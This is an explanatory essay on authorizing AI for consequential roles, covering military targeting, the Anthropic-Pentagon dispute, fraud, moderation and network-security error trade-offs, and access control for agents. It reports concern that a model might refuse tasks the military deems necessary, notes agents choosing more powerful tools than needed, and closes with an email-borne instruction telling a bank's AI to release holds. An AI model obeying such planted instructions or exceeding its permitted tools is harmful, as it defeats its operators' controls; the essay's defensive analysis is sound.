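Suppose a model makes 50 wrong identifications in 1,000, and three people review them in turn. If each catches half of the errors that reach them, about six survive. If the second and third people see only the file that the first one approved, they may catch nothing more, and 25 survive. Adding approvers helps much less than giving one of them a separate source of information.

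The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who alleged that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its output without examining the underlying intelligence. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

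If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking whether the target was male would miss many of the errors the officers described. It might reveal that a militant's phone now belonged to a woman, but not that it belonged to his brother.

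The officers also said that the definition of a militant was sometimes widened, after which the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. A change like that moves the system's operating point, so earlier accuracy figures no longer apply. The strikes often hit family homes, and the officers alleged that the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. If so, a wrong identification could kill a whole household.

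The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said military rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target is lawful.

The two accounts differ mainly on the role the system played in practice. Both could be accurate, since the army described its rules and the officers described their work. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the sample behind the 90% figure. But their accounts are detailed, and the army's statement of its rules is weak evidence of what happened under pressure. The army could settle much of this with records of how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected.

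A military can strike the wrong target even when its AI model makes no error. On February 28, 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. According to the newspaper, they had been attacking a neighbouring naval base and relied on outdated information that showed the school building as part of it. The preliminary findings did not establish that AI had selected or misidentified the school.

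If that account is right, the error began in a step where mistakes seem least harmful, keeping a record of what a building is used for. Software that ranks targets from the same database would pass the mistake on faster. But software that compared the database with recent satellite images could also catch it, so AI in reconnaissance can save lives as well as endanger them. The important question when authorizing its use is which later steps will rely on the output, and whether anyone involved in them can check it another way.

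### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems but not unarmed drones, cyber capabilities or any autonomous system that is not a weapon, so a program that only recommends targets can fall outside it. Such programs already matter in war. In 2026 the US military confirmed that it was using AI tools against Iran and said that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

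The directive's own definitions are a good argument for counting targeting software as a weapon system. The functions it lists for semi-autonomous weapons include suggesting targets to an operator and ranking them. If a munition does these things, the directive requires the Pentagon to test it realistically, train its operators and review its legality. Those requirements may not apply if a separate program does them and sends the result to the munition's operator, even though a mistake would kill the same people.

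One objection is that the category has no clear boundary. Maps, weather forecasts and translation software all contribute to strikes, and treating them all as weapons would overwhelm the reviewers. A general-purpose model creates a worse problem. If the same model helps to choose targets and summarizes supply reports, labelling it a weapon would burden the harmless job as much as the dangerous one. Slower approval could also leave analysts with older, less accurate software.

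The change might also achieve less than it appears to. Software that leaves the choice of target to an operator would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon, which would make it subject to rules on testing, training and the interface but exempt from senior review. Those rules would still be worth having, but the Pentagon could get most of the benefit with less paperwork by applying them to the role of nominating targets, whatever software performs it.

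### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who may authorize a model for a role reached two federal courts. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

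In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail, not on a judgment of how the military runs its operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

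Anthropic's restrictions covered parts of both reconnaissance and strike. The company refused some surveillance, which is an intelligence role, while its ban on autonomous warfare seems to allow a model to nominate targets for a person to approve. Its objection to surveillance was only partly about errors. Anthropic worried that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but also that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to handle. Greater accuracy would not resolve the second worry and might strengthen it.

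The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and the chain of command already determine what the military may do, and that commanders and operators answer for how they use a weapon. In its view, a supplier that adds its own limits shares in military decisions without being accountable for them. Officials also called it unworkable to negotiate over individual uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition, a requirement that would reasonably worry anyone planning an operation.

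Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business, but if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on, commanders cannot be sure they will have it when they need it.

Anthropic knew more about how Claude goes wrong, and the Pentagon knew more about its missions and the consequences of delay. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new model before use, so it was not relying on Anthropic's word alone. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but the two sides disagreed over whether a supplier's doubts should bind the buyer.

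Accepting "all lawful uses" would not by itself have put Claude in charge of a weapon. Under the 2023 directive, a new autonomous weapon would still have needed senior review unless it was exempt or had a waiver. But the Pentagon can change its own directive, whereas changing a contract also requires the supplier's consent. Anthropic's prohibition was also weak, because the company could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model, and so would have had trouble detecting a breach.

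Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The California court found no evidence for this. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was deployed, and by then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

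On August 27 the court ruled largely for Anthropic. It held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand and had misused the statute on supply chain risks. It also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. Hegseth could therefore legally have dropped Anthropic over the two prohibitions, but the wider penalties were illegal.

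A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the Pentagon in a separate case. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judges split 2–1 and applied a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract. That fear concerns future versions of Claude, so Anthropic's inability to alter a deployed version does not fully answer it. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

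On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither judgment was based on whether Claude is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon.

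### New orders and bills

On June 5, 2026, between the start of the dispute and the rulings, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. No update appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules, though the Pentagon may have replaced it without releasing the new text.

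NSPM-11 also addresses the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, and subject to temporary waivers, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A ban on secret changes is easy to defend, because an unannounced change to a model during a war could kill people. It is less clear whether a supplier may still openly refuse to sell its model for one role, and a cautious company might conclude that raising the question is risky.

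The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and calls for reliable, controllable AI, with testing to confirm it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, considers the memorandum's assurances on rights and privacy lip service. Much depends on the guidance agencies write under the memorandum, some of which will be in a classified annex.

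The Pentagon is reorganizing around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that new guidance set deadlines for the command exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it.

Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into statute. The text, based largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, also encourages the Pentagon to make full use of the technology. It would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to target one. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand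 would prohibit such help.

The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgment requires. Operators would need ways to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. A munition built to keep working after the enemy jams its radio could hardly meet that requirement, so the Pentagon might have to choose between complying and matching weapons like the V2U. Systems would also have to record how they selected their targets, which is the kind of evidence missing from the arguments over Lavender and the Kargu-2. A central database would collect reports of failures and near misses.

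The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for confirming that these systems work in realistic conditions. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

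## Flagging and blocking in moderation, fraud control and network security

An *intrusion detection system* watches a network's traffic and alerts an analyst when something looks like an attack, for example because it matches a rule describing a known one. An *intrusion prevention system* can also stop the traffic. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that administrators can usually switch off the prevention features so that the system only detects. An administrator can therefore turn a report into an action by changing one setting, while the rules and their error rates stay the same.

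### Which rules may block

A false positive in alert mode takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but in block mode it cuts off a legitimate user, such as a clinic trying to send test results to a hospital. A false negative lets the attack through in either mode. Blocking therefore makes false positives more harmful, but it stops the real attacks it detects before anyone has read the alert.

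Scarfone and Mell point out that no detector is completely accurate and that reducing either false alarms or missed attacks usually increases the other. Many organizations accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer attacks. That works for alerts, but blocking on every alert would cause constant interruptions, so administrators can choose which types of alert may trigger a block. Some products also have a simulation mode, which records what the system would have blocked without blocking anything. An administrator can run a new rule in this mode for a few weeks, check the recorded cases, and let the rule block only if it would have stopped very few legitimate users.

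Network Computing, a trade publication, also advises testing rules for false positives before allowing them to block traffic. It warns against relying on a vendor's figures, because traffic differs between networks. A rule that is nearly always right in an office might often be wrong at a university, where people run more unusual software.

The 2007 text is still the final version of the official guidance, because NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without completing it. Testing one rule at a time is harder when the detector is an AI model, because retraining can change its output on all traffic at once. A retrained model should go back to simulation mode before it blocks again.

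Attackers can exploit blocking too. Senders can fake the source address of some kinds of traffic, so Network Computing advises against blocking addresses based on such traffic. Otherwise an attacker could send suspicious messages that seem to come from a company's biggest customer, and the company's system would cut that customer off. In alert mode, the same trick would only waste an analyst's time. A test on ordinary traffic would not reveal this risk.

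### A million payments

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. It flags 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

That can still be a workable review queue. At five minutes each, the 10,890 flags take about 900 hours to check, which is a month's work for six people. If the bank blocks every flagged payment instead, it stops nearly 10,000 honest customers.

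Adjusting the detector's cut-off changes both counts. The middle row of the table shows the detector just described, and the other two rows show invented but plausible results for a stricter and a looser cut-off.

| Cut-off | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Honest payments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 400 | 500 | 55% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
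| Loose | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |

Blocking can still save money, as in Elkan's card example. If each annoyed customer costs the bank $20, as Elkan assumes, blocking at the middle cut-off costs about $200,000. The bank recovers that amount if the average fraud exceeds $222.

But this calculation makes the middle cut-off look better than it is. Moving to it from the strict one catches 300 more frauds but flags about 9,490 more honest payments, so only 3% of the extra flags are right. The bank can instead use both cut-offs, blocking payments above the strict one and sending those between the two to reviewers. It then blocks 500 honest payments instead of 9,990, and the reviewers check 9,790 payments to find the other 300 frauds. The reviewers also learn which flags were wrong, which the bank may never find out about payments it blocks.

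### Removing, demoting and queuing posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its moderation system in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). An AI model predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers.

Automatic removal requires the most confidence. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) reserves it for posts with an "extremely high likelihood" of breaking the rules. Reviewers handle less certain cases, and software orders their queue by how severe the possible violation is, how likely it is, and how fast the post is spreading. Demotion requires less certainty, since Meta does not treat a demoted post as having broken a rule. Before letting a new tool act, Meta logs what the tool would have done and has people check the results, much like the simulation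 mode in network security.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows how much the use of automation varies by type of violation. The table covers the EU in the first half of 2025. Its last column compares successful complaints with removals in the same period, although some of those complaints concern earlier removals.

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored after a complaint, per 100 removals |
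|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 1 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 8 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 2 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 4 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 3 |

Error cost alone cannot explain this pattern. Missing a threat of violence can be far worse than missing spam, yet Meta removes few threats automatically. This is probably because whether words are a threat depends on context, so the models less often classify them with high confidence.

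Since 2025 Meta has also used language models to take posts that are very likely to be harmless out of the review queue. A mistake in this seemingly clerical job can leave a harmful post online without anyone having looked at it.

### What happened when Meta required more confidence

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post. The filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off that meant Meta would catch "less bad stuff".

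Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it raised its thresholds, required several reviews before some removals and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States fell by half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

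Meta made fewer mistakes, but it also removed less, so each removal was not necessarily more likely to be right. Its removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a platform halves both its removals and its mistakes, its *precision*, the share of removals that are correct, stays the same.

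Meta's first published worldwide precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)). By the end of June 2026, they were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026)). The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the error rate may have fallen slightly or by more than half. However, that estimate and the later figures may cover different removals.

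Meta tracks the violating content it misses by measuring *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence changed little for most types of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025, and Meta attributed a further rise that spring to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 0.20–0.21%, but Meta attributes the latest increase to events in the news, and it had since changed how reviewers label samples. The higher threshold let more harmful content through, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but how much cannot be determined from these figures.

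Prevalence is also a poor measure of some harms. A humiliating post about one pupil may get only 50 views, all from classmates, so it barely affects prevalence. But it may do that pupil more harm than a violent video does to any of its thousands of viewers.

### What EU reports reveal about errors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish data on the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% but a *recall* of 52%, meaning its systems caught about half of the violations. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8%. For posts by YouTube's users, precision was 86% and recall only 0.15%. YouTube's overall accuracy was still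 98.9%, but a system that flagged nothing could score about as well because nearly all posts are harmless.

These figures are a weak basis for ranking platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in every platform's data. YouTube, for example, reported taking about 30 million actions against users' posts on its own initiative, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained only 170,000 of them.

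Small error rates still affect many people. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. If the precision of those automated removals was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of them were wrong.

Appeals are another source of evidence on errors, but they don't show the error rate for all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform is wrong. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. In the cases where it could see the content, it overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up (*Transparency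 Report*, 2026).

Successful appeals can set a minimum for the number of errors, because errors that nobody appealed can only add to it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, gives the example of a platform that makes a million removals, aims for at most 3% errors and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversed removals had been correct.

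Meta's own figures suggest how useful this check could be. In the first half of 2025, Meta restored between 5.9% and 24.7% of the Facebook posts that its automated systems had acted on, depending on the language. For the following six months, Facebook reported a precision of 96%, which would mean that only 4% of actions were wrong. Meta notes that not every restored post was an error, but for both figures to hold, about a third of the restorations would have to be of posts that weren't errors, even at the 5.9% rate. Agarwal and colleagues warn that comparing different periods can produce false findings, so the mismatch is a reason to ask Meta for figures from the same period, but it doesn't prove that Meta overstated its precision.

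Meta's headline rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any single language, probably because it includes accounts as well as posts. Facebook alone closed 109 million accounts in the EU in those six months but removed only 24 million posts. Italian speakers would learn little from the headline rate, since the rate for Italian was 23.1%.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

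Michigan treated software's fraud flags as decisions about people claiming unemployment benefits. In 2011 the state shortened those benefits and set aside money for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). Three companies built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. From October 2013 to August 2015, it issued fraud findings without human review, some of them on claims dating back to 2007 (Government Technology).

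One method used by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was particularly unreliable. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency often spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they truthfully reported no income. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017) links averaging to 72% of the findings reversed in one of its reviews.

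People found to have committed fraud had to repay their benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. One man paid a lawyer $2,000 that he had saved for taxes, and a judge found no evidence of fraud (Michigan Public, 2015). The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

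The widely quoted 93% error rate is accurate but covers only some of the cases MiDAS flagged. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in this period (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The state reviewed 22,427 that the computer had decided alone and found 93% of them wrong (Associated Press, 2017), or about 20,900. The 93% is the share of these accusations that were false, not the share of all claimants who were falsely accused. A later count put the computer's own fraud findings at 40,195, of which 85%, or about 34,000, were wrong.

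The state also reviewed cases that the computer had flagged and staff had handled to some extent. Even with this involvement, the state had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 findings (47.5%) by May 2017. Staff may have prevented some errors, or they may have received different cases. Together, the two reviews account for about 41,000 false findings, close to the roughly 40,000 wrongly accused people that the University of Michigan (2024) reports.

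If 93% of the accusations were wrong, 7% were right, close to the 8% for the bank's detector. Staff might have been able to use MiDAS's output as a list of cases to investigate, though averaged wages would still have been a poor reason to suspect anyone. The state did most of the damage by treating the accusations as final decisions. No person decided these cases, so it was clear that the software had, whereas the banks' reliance on SCHUFA's scores left room for doubt about who had decided.

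The agency says it ended automatic findings in August 2015. Nine months later, lawyers for claimants still doubted that people were really reviewing the flags (Michigan Public, 2016). The victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### When waiting for a person costs more

Michigan gained little by skipping review, because overpayments of benefits grow slowly and the state can often recover them. Other harms grow much faster. Suppose a computer may have a virus that doubles the number of infected machines every minute, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check. If the alarm is real, 1,024 machines will be infected by then. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the alarm is real, waiting leads to about ten infections on average, while disconnecting the computer immediately inconveniences one user. Blocking before review is therefore the better policy in this case.

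Fraud control and moderation can be just as urgent. A bank may be unable to recover an instant payment, and people can copy a video of an attack faster than a platform can remove it. People review every report of illegal content that Facebook receives in the EU, and the median time to act was 9.2 hours in the first half of 2025. The median time to decide a complaint, on Facebook and Instagram combined, was 0.9 hours. When posts spread quickly, removing one by mistake and restoring it within an hour could do far less harm than leaving a harmful one up for nine hours.

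That comparison makes automatic removal look better than it is, because many people never complain. Facebook received about nine complaints for every 100 posts it removed. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of EU moderation data, found that platforms act faster when they use automation, but some of that speed may come from giving machines the easier cases.

Urgency also justifies only a temporary block, because once the bank has held a payment or the administrator has disconnected a computer, a person has time to review the case. An organization that cites urgency as its reason for blocking should therefore be able to say when that review will happen.

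### Making a block cheaper

A bank can delay a payment, limit the amount or ask for proof that the customer made it, instead of simply allowing or refusing it. Suppose the bank asks for proof on all 10,890 flagged payments. If 95% of honest customers and 10% of fraudsters pass, it stops 810 frauds and about 500 honest payments, and delays the other 9,490 or so honest customers by a minute. Blocking at the strict cut-off stops about as many honest payments but only 600 frauds.

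An identity check does not help when a scammer has persuaded the real customer to pay, because that customer will pass it. A delay is more useful because it gives the customer time to talk to someone, though it could also hold up an urgent rent payment. A limit on the amount lets the rent through and caps the loss if the bank has guessed wrong.

Network administrators can block an address for a short time. Network Computing warns against long blocks because internet providers often reassign addresses, and the new user would then be blocked.

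Platforms can demote a post until someone has reviewed it, but its author may not notice the demotion and so may never complain. In the EU, 56% of complaints about Facebook's demotions for nudity succeeded, and software had made all of those demotions. An action that harms each person only slightly can still do a lot of harm if a platform uses it carelessly and at scale.

A quick appeal reduces the harm of a block only if people know about the block, can wait and can reach someone able to reverse it. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and in 72% of its decisions it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. That is a long wait for someone who needs the account for their income, and the platform does not have to follow the ruling. Meta is moving more of its enforcement to AI, but people still make the final decisions on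 appeals over disabled accounts, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

Reversing a block does not correct the rule that caused it. Meta's database of banned images once included a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man, so Meta's software removed the cartoon whenever someone posted it. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until its Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews its decisions, took up the case. After the first few successful appeals, Meta could have switched that entry from removing posts to flagging them until someone had checked whether the cartoon belonged in the database.

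## Writing down what each role may do

When an organization authorizes a role for a model, it can write down what the model may do, how often it may be wrong and what would end the permission. Meta, for example, could have decided in advance how many successful appeals would stop a database entry from being used to remove posts.

### An authorization sheet

The sheet below covers one language model in three roles at an invented bank. All entries are illustrations, and a real bank would need its own figures.

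| | Sort customer emails | Hold suspicious transfers | Estimate the risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and population | Emails in English from personal customers | Instant transfers by personal customers, and their files | Personal loan applications up to €20,000, and the applicants' files |
| Permitted actions | Add a label, such as "reports fraud", to the customer's file | Delay a transfer for up to two hours | Show a loan officer the estimated chance of default, with reasons |
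| Forbidden actions | Reply to customers or change their details | Refuse a transfer or freeze an account | Approve, refuse or price a loan |
| Tolerated false positives | "Reports fraud" on 1% of other emails | Holds on 0.1% of honest transfers | Cautions on 15% of people who would repay |
| Tolerated false negatives | No label on 5% of fraud reports | No hold on 50% of frauds | No caution on 30% of people who would default |
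| Action threshold | 1% chance that the email reports fraud | 9% chance of fraud | None, as the model never acts alone; it shows a caution above a 17% chance of default |
| Who receives deferred cases | A customer service clerk, the same day | The fraud analyst on duty, within two hours | A senior loan officer |
| Permission stops if | A weekly sample exceeds either error limit | No analyst is on duty, or the model holds over 200 transfers in an hour | Loan officers change their first view to match the estimate in over 10% of a monthly sample |
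| Expiry | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Accountable owner | Head of customer service | Head of payments | Head of consumer lending |

The thresholds come from the formula for unequal errors. The bank estimates that a wrong "reports fraud" label costs €1 and a missed report costs €100, so the model should add the label once the chance of a fraud report reaches 1/101, or about 1%. A wrong hold costs €50 and a missed fraud €500, which gives a threshold of 50/550, or about 9%. For loans, the bank uses the five-to-one ratio from Elkan's loan data, which gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%.

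Whoever writes down a tolerated error rate has to state what it is a share of. As with the payment detector described earlier, the model can hold only a small share of honest transfers and still be wrong in most of its holds. Here, about two thirds of holds would be wrong if one transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent and the model only just meets both limits. The staff who will answer the complaints need to know that figure too.

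Listing a forbidden action is useful when one small change would enable it, even though the model may only do what the sheet permits. For example, an engineer could turn a two-hour delay into a refusal by altering one number. Listing refusal as forbidden makes clear that this change would need a new authorization.

Deferred cases need a deadline and a default as well as a recipient. At this bank, a held transfer goes through after two hours if the analyst hasn't decided. If it were rejected instead, the model would in effect be refusing payments whenever the analysts were busy, which the sheet forbids.

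The bank should suspend a permission based on conditions it can measure before anything goes badly wrong. For loans, it tests the model's effective role by comparing officers' views before and after they see the model's estimate. If officers often change their views to match the estimate, their trust may be justified, but the bank should then authorize the larger role openly. The bank should also suspend all three roles whenever the model changes, until it has tested the new version.

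An expiry date ends a permission even if nobody has noticed a problem. The role's owner needs the power to stop it, but shouldn't be the only person who estimates its error costs. For example, the head of payments answers for fraud losses, but customers bear most of the harm when a payment is wrongly held.

### Three ways to grade a role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent by the part its user plays, much as Directive 3000.09 grades a weapon by who selects the target. At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who plans and acts alongside the agent and can take over its work at any time. At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives the agent feedback and direction but can't take over directly. At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, who steps in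 only when the agent gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment. To find an agent's level, testers would put a person on standby and measure the least help the agent needs to reach a set success rate. This measures how much the agent depends on people, not how much harm it could do. They acknowledge that an agent that can earn money only after a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

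A second method is to grade the action by how many people it could affect if it is wrong, and whether anyone could undo it faster than the damage spreads.

A third method uses the sector's risk class, as the FDA does for medical devices and M-25-21 does for federal agencies. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as *high-risk* if they are intended for uses listed in its Annex III, in areas such as hiring, policing and credit. These systems must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

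The table applies all three methods to two of the bank's roles and to one it has forbidden, freezing accounts.

| Action | User's part | Reversibility and reach | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a transfer for two hours | High autonomy: nobody approves it first | Low concern: it affects one payment and soon ends | Not high-risk |
| Freeze an account until the customer proves their identity | High autonomy: nobody approves it first | High concern: the customer may be unable to pay rent | Not high-risk |
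| Estimate the risk of default | Low autonomy: a loan officer decides | Medium concern: a wrong refusal is hard to notice, but the applicant can try another lender | High-risk |

The methods give different results in every row. The EU column follows the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a system that scores people's creditworthiness for loans is high-risk, while one whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is not, even if its output later feeds a credit assessment. Human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, so a model that advises a loan officer is in the same class as one that refuses loans by itself, although they are at opposite ends of the five-level scale.

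Human involvement can affect whether a listed use is exempt. A provider can claim the exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects departures from past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The bank's loan role is ineligible because it profiles people. It also evaluates each applicant, which the European Commission considers more than preparation.

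A law can reasonably ignore the human check when it sorts uses into classes, because otherwise a firm could escape its duties by hiring someone to click "approve". But this makes the class a poor guide to how much autonomy the model should have. Reversibility and reach are the closest measures of error cost, so the bank should use them to choose the grade. It can then describe the grade by the part the user plays. The risk class determines which legal duties come with the role.

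### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Software outside the model can enforce part of the sheet regardless of what the model outputs. The usual method is *role-based access control*, in which an organization attaches permissions to a role and then assigns users to it. A related principle, *least privilege*, is that a user should have only the permissions the job requires. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) proposes two layers of permissions for AI agents. The role sets the most an agent may ever do, and each step of a task gets only the *tools* it needs, which are functions the model can call to act outside itself, such as one that sends an email.

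*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should check every tool call when the model makes it, because a broad login issued at the start would cover everything that follows. A valid login identifies the agent but doesn't show that the customer or employee behind the task had the authority to request the action.

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically use all its tools whether or not the current task requires them. Relying on the model to choose only the tools it needs is risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Leaving out tools that a role doesn't need is safer. For example, an email role with no function for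 sending messages can't reply to a customer, whatever instructions it receives.

The bank should also give each role its own login, even though one model fills all three. A fraudster might send an email telling the bank's AI to release every hold on an account. If the model uses one login for everything, it might obey while sorting the email. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without permission to do something gets it done through a program that has permission. With separate logins, the email role can't release holds, so the most it can do is add a wrong label.

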